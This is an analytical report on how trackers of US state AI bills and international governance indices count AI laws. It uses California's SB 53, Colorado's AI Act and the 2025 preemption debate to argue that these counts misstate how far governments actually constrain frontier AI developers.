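# What counts of AI bills and governance indices miss about regulatory constraint

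## Bill trackers, governance indices and what counts as a constraint

A legislative tracker is a maintained list of bills or laws on one subject, usually with totals by place and year. Trade associations, universities, advocacy groups and commercial monitoring firms keep trackers of AI law. Most of the counts cover US states, because state legislators write most of the bills. A governance index scores a country or company on several indicators of how it governs AI, such as whether the country has a national AI strategy or the company publishes a safety policy, and combines the scores into a grade or ranking. Journalists, lobbyists and officials cite both bill counts and index scores to show how heavily or lightly governments regulate AI. Neither clearly measures what governments actually require the most advanced AI developers to do or stop them from doing.

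A bill tracker's total depends on its rule for including bills. The list behind MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) covers the combined interests of the monitoring firm's hundreds of clients, so an "AI-related" bill may set up a study committee, fund AI education or concern driverless cars. By late November, the list held 1,136 bills introduced in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) includes only measures likely to create compliance work for private companies, and it counted 210 for the same year.

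An entry in a policy tracker need not be a restriction. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to fight state AI laws. Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Executive Order on a National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2025), an entry in an international tracker, lists the order under design and testing standards and marks it "in force". A simple total of AI policies would therefore include an order meant to remove rules.

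### From bill to working law

California illustrates how a US state bill becomes law, since many of the leading AI companies work there and other states follow broadly the same process. A member of either chamber introduces the bill. A committee studies it, often hears witnesses, and may amend it. The committee then votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. If the chamber approves the bill, the other chamber repeats the process. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law unsigned, and two thirds of both chambers can override a veto. Only a fraction of bills reach a floor vote, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

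An enacted law may still require nothing of anybody. According to the California Secretary of State's *Bill Chapters*, an ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January of the following year unless its text sets a later date, while an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote, can take effect at once. Some statutes also have a separate operative date, which Capitol Weekly describes as the point when the new law "actually springs into life". Enforcement then depends on an authority using its powers, and a court can block it.

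Colorado's AI Act was signed by Governor Jared Polis in May 2024 but replaced before it took effect. It put duties on organisations that build or use "high-risk" systems for decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans. The state postponed the start date twice (Crowell & Moring, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). Before the new start date of 30 June 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the US Justice Department intervened on its side, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*). On 14 May Polis signed a narrower replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The state's attorney general must write rules before then, and only the attorney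 general will be able to enforce them (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*).

So a list of enacted laws could have carried the original act for two years, during which its duties never applied to anyone.

### Developers, deployers and the frontier

AI statutes usually distinguish the developer, an organisation that builds an AI system, from the deployer, one that uses it in its business. A bank that buys software to screen loan applicants is a deployer. The distinction matters for counting because a law on how insurers may use algorithms is an AI law under almost any tracker's rule, even though it does not regulate the company that trained the underlying model.

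Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify them with a compute threshold, an amount of calculation used in training above which a law applies. They use compute as a proxy for capability, which is harder to define and harder to know in advance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, each a single arithmetic step. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

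SB 53 also has a second test, based on size. Every frontier developer must publish certain information about its models, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies in that upper tier at roughly five to eight. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he vetoed SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin calls a stricter version of the same law in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A count of bills passed by the legislature would include both, although only SB 53 imposes legal obligations.

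### What makes a constraint binding

In law, a rule is binding if it imposes a duty rather than making a recommendation. In optimisation, a constraint is binding only if removing it would change the best choice. For example, a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour does not bind a car with a top speed of 150. Judging how far governments restrain AI companies requires the second sense, so a binding constraint here means a rule or order that makes a developer act differently than it would have without it.

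Five questions help to establish whether a given rule is one:

1. Is the rule in force?
2. Does it apply to frontier developers?
3. Does it require anything they would not do anyway?
4. Who can penalise a breach, and how heavily?
5. Has anyone enforced it, or can outsiders see that developers obey it?

A statute's effective date and definitions usually show whether it is in force and whom it covers. Colorado's first act fails the first of these tests, while SB 53 passes both. Whether SB 53 requires anything new is much harder to say, because that depends on what companies would have done without the law, which nobody can observe. Brookings points out that the governance of frontier AI rested largely on voluntary commitments before SB 53 turned them into duties with penalties. For a company that had already chosen to publish a safety framework, a duty to publish one changes its conduct only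 if it would otherwise have let the framework lapse or weakened it. That could well happen under commercial pressure, but it is a guess about the future. Other parts of the act look more like new work, such as the duty on large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

The SB 53 entry in BillTrack50 (2025), a commercial bill tracker, lists a maximum penalty of $1 million. One such fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year, though the publicity might well hurt the company more than the fine. An absence of enforcement actions could mean that every company complies or that no official is checking, so evidence of compliance has to count alongside fines and lawsuits.

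None of the five questions mentions a bill, and some constraints never pass through a legislature. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) notes that by mid-2026 the Trump administration had cited national security to delay or limit the release of some of the most advanced models. General laws can also constrain the use of AI. A consumer-protection statute that never mentions AI still covers a company that deceives its customers with a chatbot, but a search for AI bills will not find it.

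### The thousand bills

These distinctions matter to more than lawyers because bill counts became an argument in 2025 for taking AI regulation away from the states.

On 9 May, Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, urged Congress to get serious about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. They wrote that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months, almost eight a day, and that the "growing patchwork" could undermine American innovation. They proposed either a single national standard or a "learning period moratorium" on new state rules. House Republicans put a ten-year version of the moratorium into that year's budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", as well as laws on AI systems and automated decisions (IAPP, *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium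 on state-level AI enforcement*).

Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, gave the number to a House committee and attributed it to "some counts", according to The Washington Times (2025). Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, opened the case for the moratorium with "over a thousand" bills and wrote that they had already created a fragmented regulatory landscape. The Markup's *Congress Moves to Cut Off States’ AI Regulations* (2025), published the week the committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24, used a lower count of nearly 600 from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports AI legislation. The House passed the moratorium, but the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

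The argument came back on December 8, when David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and cited more than 1,200 state bills and over 100 enacted measures, according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025). Three days later Trump signed the executive order. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counts more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in state legislatures and calls the result "a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements". This describes bills as if they were already rules. A pending bill can cost a company money in lobbying and planning, but it cannot require a disclosure until it becomes law, and most bills never do.

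The number does not appear in the order itself. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) says that state-by-state regulation creates a patchwork "by definition". The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with those laws would lose some federal broadband money. By June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding funds under the order, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, though the Justice Department had joined xAI's case against Colorado.

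Defenders of state laws answered with their own counts. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, a rebuttal for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters and Weiland (2025) found that governors had signed 219, or 21%, of the 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025 in a university database. Of those 219, 136 came from states that Trump won in 2024, which weakens the complaint that a few big Democratic states were setting national policy. They also noted that a thousand bills is about 0.4% of everything state legislators introduce in a year. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* (2025), the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that he would be surprised if more than about 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier development. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?* for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, responded to Sacks's figure of 1,200 by noting that only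 33 of the 276 AI-related laws states enacted from 2023 to 2025 contained rules specifically for developers or deployers.

These replies show that a thousand bills do not amount to a thousand rules. They do less to weaken the case for preemption, because the better version of that case doesn't depend on the number of bills. Frazier and Thierer gave the example of New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, which would have required yearly outside inspections of large AI developers. If even a handful of states passed something similar, they argued, companies would need different auditors working to different standards in each. The number of bills and the share that pass have little bearing on this argument, which concerns how a few statutes would interact. When few bills pass, the burden may be light, or one of them may be a demanding law in the state where the companies are. Hayden accepts that a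 well-tailored federal preemption could be useful.

Safety advocates make the opposite complaint, that too little binds the companies. Hester and Marcus, a Maryland state senator and a New York University psychologist, opposed the moratorium, arguing that self-regulation had repeatedly failed and that only the states were in a position to lead. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, said that the December order helped Silicon Valley's leaders shield their companies from accountability (*Trump’s AI executive order promises ‘one rulebook’*). As of late September 2026, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The lack of a federal statute is good evidence for the advocates' view,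 but it is not conclusive, because the administration has put holds on model releases.

Both kinds of argument were still in use at the end of 2026. On 1 December, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called for a consistent national approach because nearly every state with an active legislative session had introduced AI legislation (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). That July, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had judged the Great American AI Act by its contents. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but argues that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law.

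## Counting bills and laws by keyword

The organisations behind the thousand-bill figure and competing counts use similar methods. They collect the text of bills from the fifty state legislatures, search it for AI terms, and discard results that have little to do with AI. Their totals differ because they make different choices in these steps and stop counting on different dates.

### From bill text to total

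The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, documents each step of its method. The researchers download bulk files from Plural Policy, a nonpartisan organisation that gathers bill texts and histories from every state legislature, and have collected more than 1.4 million bills on all subjects. Software checks each bill's title, and its full text where available, against about 128 search patterns. Terms such as "neural network", "deepfake" or "automated decision system" mark a bill as "core", meaning that it is mainly about AI. Other technical terms, such as "computer vision", mark a bill as "adjacent", meaning that AI comes up within another policy area, as in a health bill that regulates diagnostic software.

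The hardest part is choosing the terms. The Denver team coded about 650 bills by hand to test its search patterns and dropped 36 patterns that were too generic, including "data", "bias", "token" and "temperature", which have technical meanings in machine learning and ordinary ones elsewhere. But a very short list of terms misses relevant laws. A search for "artificial intelligence" alone will miss a law on automated decision systems that never uses the phrase.

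The Denver team then compares its results with the AI list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association that serves state legislators and their staff. Five NCSL sources supply about 2,600 bills going back to 2019. Software matches them by state and bill number, after standardizing variants such as "SB 123" and "S123". Plural's bulk files have no standard label for a bill's progress, so the team uses the NCSL's status field to identify which bills advanced. Introductions are therefore fairly easy to count automatically, but someone still has to follow each bill to count enacted laws.

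Other trackers use different sources and definitions. Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab builds its database mainly from LegiScan, another service that collects legislative records. Winters and Weiland describe the database as including "everything". MultiState starts from the bills its staff already follow for clients, which they sort into dozens of AI subtopics. The definition in MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* covers study committees, AI education, driverless cars, facial recognition, budget items that encourage AI investment, and "right to compute" laws, which limit what governments may restrict.

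For the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), staff search the websites of all fifty state legislatures for the phrase "artificial intelligence". According to a footnote in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the state tracker counts only laws that contain the phrase in their final version. According to the methods appendix, however, Stanford HAI also adds AI-related laws from MultiState's tracker that lack the phrase. If the appendix is right, the AI Index and MultiState totals are not independent, and their closeness is weaker evidence that either is correct.

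### Companion, carried-over and omnibus bills

Legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers as companion bills. New York's RAISE Act, for example, was both Assembly Bill 6453 and Senate Bill 6953. A tracker that identifies bills by state and number, as Denver's does, will list such a proposal twice unless someone merges the entries. Only one of the two bills can become law, so companion bills inflate bill counts much more than law counts. MultiState's published note on its method gives no rule for counting them.

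Carried-over bills complicate comparisons between years. Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years. According to MultiState, 44 states entered the second year of a session in 2026. In 23 of them, unfinished bills from 2025 carried over, and in the other 21, sponsors who wanted to try again had to file new bills. A tracker of "active" bills, as Winters and Weiland describe Vanderbilt's, would normally include the carried-over bills in 2026. A tracker of new introductions would leave them out but would count each refiled proposal a second time. The choice of tracker mattered less in 2025, when only New Jersey and Virginia were in a second year.

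Omnibus bills push totals down because an act with a dozen AI provisions still counts once. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act each year that includes many smaller bills members first proposed separately. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) cites the act as an example of why the AI Index may undercount.

An amendment can also cause an old law to be counted as a new AI law. France's 2021 law on access to cultural works merged two regulators and strengthened measures against online piracy. In 2024 French legislators amended it to let the merged regulator use AI in its anti-piracy work, and the AI Index listed the law among that year's AI legislation.

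### Four totals for 2025

| Tracker | Inclusion rule | AI laws, 2025 | Counted to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt AI Law Lab | Broad search of state legislative records | 219 | 11 August | Winters and Weiland |
| NYU Center on Technology Policy | AI laws, with data centre laws in a separate category | 159 | End of year | Babwah Brennen |
| Stanford AI Index | "Artificial intelligence" in the final text, perhaps with additions from MultiState | 150 | End of year | Stanford HAI |
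| MultiState | Wide list of topics, including autonomous vehicles and facial recognition | 144 | End of year | MultiState |

Small differences between these counts mean little. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports that 144 of 1,208 bills became law, while the firm's tracker page reports 145 of the same 1,208.

Vanderbilt's much higher total, 219, comes from a mid-August snapshot, taken before California's governor had signed SB 53 and most of that year's other AI bills. California ranked only 12th for signed AI bills in that snapshot, whereas Stanford HAI puts it first for the full year, with 20 laws. A full-year Vanderbilt figure would therefore have been higher than 219. NYU's count was 121 on 1 July and reached 159 only in December, according to Babwah Brennen, so Vanderbilt's rule must let in at least 60 more laws than NYU's.

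Georgia shows how much two lists can differ. Winters and Weiland name it among the leading states for AI bills signed in 2025. But the AI Index's running total for Georgia was three laws at the end of both 2024 and 2025, which implies that its staff found no new Georgia law in 2025. Timing can't explain the difference, because Winters and Weiland's count ended earlier and still included more new laws.

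MultiState used one of the widest definitions but reported the lowest total, probably because a list of topics and a text search are broad in different ways. MultiState's staff will include a law on testing driverless cars whatever words it uses, but they have little reason to include one that mentions AI in passing. A phrase search includes any law that contains the phrase. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI's examples of state AI legislation included a Massachusetts act and a New York law requiring social media companies to publish their terms of service. The Massachusetts act put $1.26 billion into public information technology, cybersecurity and broadband, of which $25 million was for AI and machine learning in state government.

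NYU's count of AI laws depends on whether data centre laws are included. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counted 345 state technology laws in eight categories, with separate categories for AI and data centres. States passed 37 data centre laws that year, most of which extended tax incentives. Counting them as AI laws would raise NYU's AI total from 159 to 196, a bigger change than the gap between NYU's and MultiState's totals.

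The trackers also show different growth rates. Stanford HAI's count of state laws rose from 131 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, or about 15%. MultiState's rose from 99 to 144, or about 45%. A speaker can therefore accurately cite Stanford to argue that state lawmaking is levelling off, or MultiState to argue that it is accelerating.

Narrower lists give far smaller totals. The Future of Privacy Forum's count of 210 bills leaves out "hundreds of additional bills" that mention AI only in passing, update criminal codes, support workforce training or set up task forces. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' tracker covers only measures that apply to private organisations and are not confined to one sector. Winters and Weiland report that it held 56 bills by July 2025, six of which had passed.

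The broad totals give every law the same weight. MultiState's 144 laws include SB 53, but also a Mississippi law on an AI task force and a Connecticut law that allows testing of autonomous vehicles. When the firm read the texts, it found specific mandates on private developers or deployers in only 28.

### The international ranking

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index also ranks G20 countries by the number of AI-related laws they passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States is first with 25, followed by South Korea with 17, France and Japan with ten each, and Italy with nine. China has one, as do Argentina, Canada and India.

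The data come from the international tracker Digital Policy Alert. Its software works in four stages, which Stanford HAI describes in the appendix:

1. An AI agent that operates a web browser visits a fixed set of legislative websites, runs searches in the local language for terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm", and collects the pages it finds.
2. Google's Gemini model reads each document, judges whether it is AI-relevant legislation and labels its type, such as primary legislation, secondary regulation or executive order. The software discards documents below a set level of relevance.
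3. Gemini reads the remaining laws again to record their sectors, aims, responsible agencies and status, along with the number and title, which help to remove duplicates.
4. Gemini extracts the passages that support its classifications, so that a person can check them.

AI Index staff then reviewed the results "to verify all inclusions". This kind of review catches laws that don't belong, but not laws that the software missed.

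For the 2025 edition, staff searched the full text of laws from 116 countries and territories for "artificial intelligence" in the local language, and found 204 laws. The 2026 edition uses a new method and covers only the G20. According to a footnote, its numbers may differ from earlier ones because the method has changed, and the differences are large.

| Country | Laws 2016–24, 2025 edition | Laws 2016–25, 2026 edition |
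|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

A country's place in this ranking depends heavily on the counting method. Russia's running total fell from 20 laws in the older edition to five in the newer one, even though the newer edition adds a year. A running total should fall only if a country repeals laws faster than it passes them. The older edition counted seven Russian AI laws in 2024 alone, the most of any country and more than the newer edition counts for the whole decade. The relevance test probably removed laws that mention AI only briefly, while the wider search terms probably added some in Japan and South Korea that the single phrase had missed.

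The ranking leaves out the EU's AI Act, a serious omission for anyone asking what governments require of frontier developers. For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI counted only national laws and hoped to add supranational ones later. The EU has no entry in the 2026 ranking either, although it is a member of the G20. The ranking counts Italy's 2025 AI law, which sets out national principles in line with the EU act, but no listed total includes the act itself, whose duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

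The ranking also leaves out most rules made by ministries and regulators, because it covers bills passed into law. China has regulated AI largely through such rules, including its March 2025 labelling rules for AI-generated content. The AI Index lists those rules in its timeline of the year's major policy events but doesn't count them as laws. This exclusion has not always been strict. One of the five laws that Stanford HAI highlighted in the 2025 edition was a Belgian royal decree, issued by the executive, that set up a committee to advise the government on AI.

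So the counts of one law for China and 25 for the United States are poor evidence of how much each country constrains its AI developers. The 2026 edition's federal example is the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The act applies to people who share images and the platforms that host them, rather than to AI developers. The same chapter describes the United States as lacking comprehensive federal AI legislation. Japan's example is a law to promote AI research and use, and it counts as much as South Korea's framework act or any other statute on the list.

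### Fifty-eight federal "regulations"

The AI Index separately counts what it calls AI-related regulations from the US federal government. The count was one in 2016, 25 in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. Stanford HAI searched for "artificial intelligence" in the Federal Register, where agencies publish rules, notices and other official documents. The index's appendix doesn't describe any test of whether a document imposes a duty, removes one or does neither.

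The examples in the chapter show that orders removing rules count the same as rules. Stanford HAI's table of AI-related regulations "enacted through federal rules and executive orders during 2025" includes "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", the order in which Trump told agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under President Biden's 2023 AI order. It also includes the December order against state AI laws and orders to promote AI education and help American companies export AI products.

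The table also includes the AI Diffusion rule, an export control that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. The rule governed the sale of advanced chips abroad and, for the first time, the transfer of some closed model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. It targeted frontier AI much more directly than most of the list. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, as the table notes, but it is still counted among the year's regulations. By contrast, the AI Index dropped repealed statutes from its 2025 count of national laws.

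Biden's order had included reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, which were among the federal government's few direct demands on frontier developers. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The count of federal regulations went from 59 to 58 that year, so someone looking only at the chart would conclude that federal regulation had held steady.

The mix of sources did change. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued the most documents, with 14. In 2025 the Executive Office of the President issued 28, close to half of the total. Unlike the total, a breakdown by agency shows that AI policy had moved into the White House, but it does not show the direction of that policy.

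Some of the other entries are regulations only in a loose sense. The 2024 examples in Stanford HAI include a Federal Election Commission interpretation, which is useful guidance but only confirms that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology a campaign uses.

### Counting as a measure of attention

The publishers of these counts acknowledge their limits. Stanford HAI warns that "volume is also not a measure of significance", since one major law can have more effect than dozens of narrow ones. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the G20 series for a general audience, includes a similar warning beside the chart. MultiState treats the growing number of bills as a sign of "the high level of interest from policymakers".

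The counts are best at measuring interest in AI. A legislator who files an AI bill thinks the subject deserves some effort, whether or not the bill passes or would restrict anybody. Other signs of attention are broadly correlated with the counts. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI compared the number of AI laws in selected countries with how often AI came up in their parliamentary proceedings. Countries that discussed AI more generally had more AI laws, although Belgium, Portugal and Russia were exceptions. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from five in 2017 to 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025. Unlike a keyword search of laws, that series includes a hearing only if AI was its central subject.

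The counts can also show which issues are drawing legislators' attention. Babwah Brennen found that state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 and enacted 14 laws. The two states that enacted such laws in 2025 both had Democratic majorities. The 2026 laws came from six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. A count is a reasonable way to observe each party's interest in the issue, because that interest doesn't depend on how strict the laws are.

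Even here, the legislative calendar can distort year-to-year comparisons. NYU counted 109 AI laws as of 1 July 2026, down from 121 on the same date a year earlier, and the number of states that had passed one fell from 39 to 29. Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, as Babwah Brennen and colleagues had pointed out in advance. The change in running totals between editions of the AI Index suggests that it counted 31 laws from those four states in 2025, about a fifth of the national total. If NYU's figures for them were even roughly similar, the other 46 states passed more AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025.

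## Reading and classifying the bills

A search for the words "artificial intelligence" can find a law, but someone has to read it to learn what it requires. Several organisations have read recent AI bills and sorted them by what they require and of whom. These classifications are more direct evidence of regulatory constraint than bill totals are, but they depend on how the reader defines the categories, and two careful readers can classify the same law differently.

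### MultiState's 136 laws

By 21 November 2025, MultiState had tracked 136 AI-related laws from that year's sessions. Its analysts found that 26 of them, or 19%, placed a mandate (a legal duty to do something or refrain from it) on a private developer or deployer. They call a mandate narrow if it covers only a particular industry, profession or use.

| What the law does | Laws | Example |
|---|---|---|
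| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | Texas: apps and websites must remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a request |
| Binds only public bodies | 19 | California: police must reveal when AI wrote a report |
| Contains no mandate | 26 | Mississippi: a task force to study AI |
| Broad mandate on developers | 4 | California: SB 53 |
| Narrow mandate on developers | 6 | New York: AI companions need a protocol for users who mention self-harm |
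| Broad mandate on deployers | 1 | Utah: some professionals must disclose that a customer is dealing with AI |
| Narrow mandate on deployers | 15 | Nevada: AI may not make the final decision to cut utility service in a disaster |

Of the four broad developer laws, only SB 53 was aimed at frontier developers. The other three apply to companies of any size. A Texas act bans using AI to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. One California law stops defendants from arguing in court that an AI system caused the harm on its own. Starting in 2027, another will bar platforms from knowingly offering generative systems that don't include required hidden labels in their output. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The signing came after MultiState's cut-off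 and brought the year's total of laws aimed at frontier developers to two.

Some of MultiState's classifications are debatable. The Texas deepfake law in the table puts a duty on private apps and websites, but MultiState counts it among the 110 laws without a mandate on developers or deployers. MultiState first uses Utah's SB 332 to illustrate laws that merely confirm that fraud with AI is still fraud, then lists it as the only broad mandate on deployers. The 2025 law only postponed the expiry of a 2024 law. The California law on court defences removes an argument from defendants but imposes no duty on them. Reclassifying a few such laws would not change the finding that most of the 136 impose no mandate on private developers or deployers.

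A comparison with other readers suggests more disagreement than these cases do. The Future of Privacy Forum discusses three laws enacted in 2025 that are missing from MultiState's 26: a Connecticut act on automated decisions, a Utah act on high-risk uses of generative AI, and a Montana act that requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure facilities. Those facilities can meet the requirement with a plan they already prepared under federal rules, so a reader could reasonably decide that the Montana act adds little.

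Hayden counts 33 laws with developer or deployer rules, from 12 states over three years. MultiState counts 26, from 13 states in 2025 alone. Hayden must therefore have left out some laws that MultiState included, although the two describe the category in nearly the same words.

Hayden also relabels MultiState's category, describing the 26 as laws that "directly regulated AI companies". At least nine mainly bind organisations and professionals that use AI rather than build it. Three cover health insurers or the reviewers who approve treatment. The others cover clinicians, nurses, schools, public utilities, food delivery platforms, and the licensed professionals and telemarketers in Utah's law. The true number of laws on AI companies is therefore smaller than 26, and using it would have strengthened Hayden's argument that states regulate these companies lightly.

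### Estimating how many bills matter

Reading a thousand bills takes much more work than reading 136 laws, and the best-known estimates for bills are rougher. Steven Adler, who published a rebuttal of the thousand-bill figure during the moratorium fight, examined bills directly and drew on other people's analyses. He concluded that roughly 40% were not really about AI, leaving about 600 of every 1,000, and that roughly 90% of those put no specific requirements on developers, leaving about 60. He judged that no more than about 40 were likely to matter for frontier development.

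The result of this calculation depends mostly on the 90% figure. If the true share were 85%, 90 bills would remain, and at 95% only 30 would. MultiState's reading offers some support. Ten of its 136 laws, or 7%, put mandates on developers, which is close to the 6% of bills that remain in Adler's calculation. Adler also estimated that about 80% of bills fail. At that rate, 40 relevant bills would produce eight laws, but states passed only two aimed at frontier developers in 2025. Frontier bills may fail more often than others, or Adler's 40 may include bills that affect frontier developers without being aimed at them.

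Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, reached a similar number that August in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*. He set aside bills that order a government report and bills that punish people for spreading malicious deepfakes, many of which duplicate existing law, which left "several dozen" substantive bills. He published no list, so nobody can check how he sorted them. Ball and Adler agree that the thousand-bill figure is an exaggeration, but their counts don't confirm each other, because Ball's measures something different and includes substantive rules on any use of AI, such as hiring or health care.

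A law's subject is a poor guide to how much it demands of a particular company. Two laws on mental health alarmed Ball more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act did. One, in Illinois, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Ball asked how a company could comply when a user tells a general-purpose chatbot that they feel lonely and want help. The Future of Privacy Forum, which is less hostile to state regulation, also thinks developers may need safeguards to stop people from using general-purpose models as therapists. MultiState reasonably classes the Illinois law as narrow because it concerns one profession, but a frontier developer might have to change how its main product responds to millions of ordinary requests.

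Other organisations screen bills by whether they affect private companies. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the NCSL tracked 589 AI bills focused on the private sector in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's list for 2025 has 210 bills, and the IAPP's had 56 in July of that year. Lists of "private-sector AI bills" can therefore differ tenfold in length.

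The Future of Privacy Forum sorts its 210 bills into four groups, covering particular uses of AI, particular technologies, legal liability, and government use. It includes government-use bills, about 30% of the list, if they are likely to affect vendors. Six or seven bills (2.9%) concerned frontier or foundation models. By October, governors had signed 11 of the bills that directly affected the private sector, and nine more were awaiting their decisions. Those 20 bills are about 9% of the list. The report's introduction also puts enactments at around 9%, but it describes most of them as concerning government use or state investment. A reader could therefore cite the report as evidence of either 20 laws on industry or far fewer.

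The IAPP's tracker covers only cross-sector bills, so it suits a company that wants to know which general AI laws it must follow. It is less useful for following trends, because legislators have moved away from general laws. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan acknowledge that the tracker misses many of the trends they describe. Early in 2026, for example, legislators in 30 states were considering more than 60 bills centred on chatbots. A tracker of general laws could shrink while chatbot rules multiplied.

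### Coding laws in detail

Most of these schemes assign each bill to one group, but a law can require an audit, fund a research centre and create a criminal offence all at once. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology runs an archive that records such features separately. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, describe 77 yes-or-no codes in five domains:

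- Risk factors are properties of an AI system that make harm more likely, such as bias or poor security.
- Harms are the consequences a document is meant to prevent, such as injury or financial loss.
- Governance strategies are the means it uses, such as disclosure, testing or a new institution.
- Incentives are the rewards and penalties for compliance, such as subsidies and fines.
- Application domains are the sectors it addresses, such as transport or defence.

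An annotator reads the whole document and decides whether each code applies. Only text with practical effect counts, so a preamble about the dangers of bias does not qualify for the bias code. A second person then reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the annotator. The team also divides large acts, such as the annual defence authorisation, into separate entries, which avoids undercounting omnibus laws.

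AGORA is unusual in publishing a measure of agreement between coders. Two separate teams, each with an annotator and a reviewer, coded the same 21 documents. A simple percentage of agreement can mislead when a code rarely applies, because two careless coders who never use it will agree every time. Arnold and colleagues therefore report Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance:

AC1 = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

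Here p_a is the share of documents on which the teams agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. For a yes-or-no code, p_e is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average rate at which the two teams apply the code. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The overall score was 0.83, which is good, but scores for individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1. Chance agreement (p_e) can never exceed one half, so a score of 0.43 means that the teams disagreed on at least six of the 21 documents. The test used only documents already in the archive. A single person decides whether each document belongs there, so the published score doesn't measure agreement on inclusion, where the trackers differ most.

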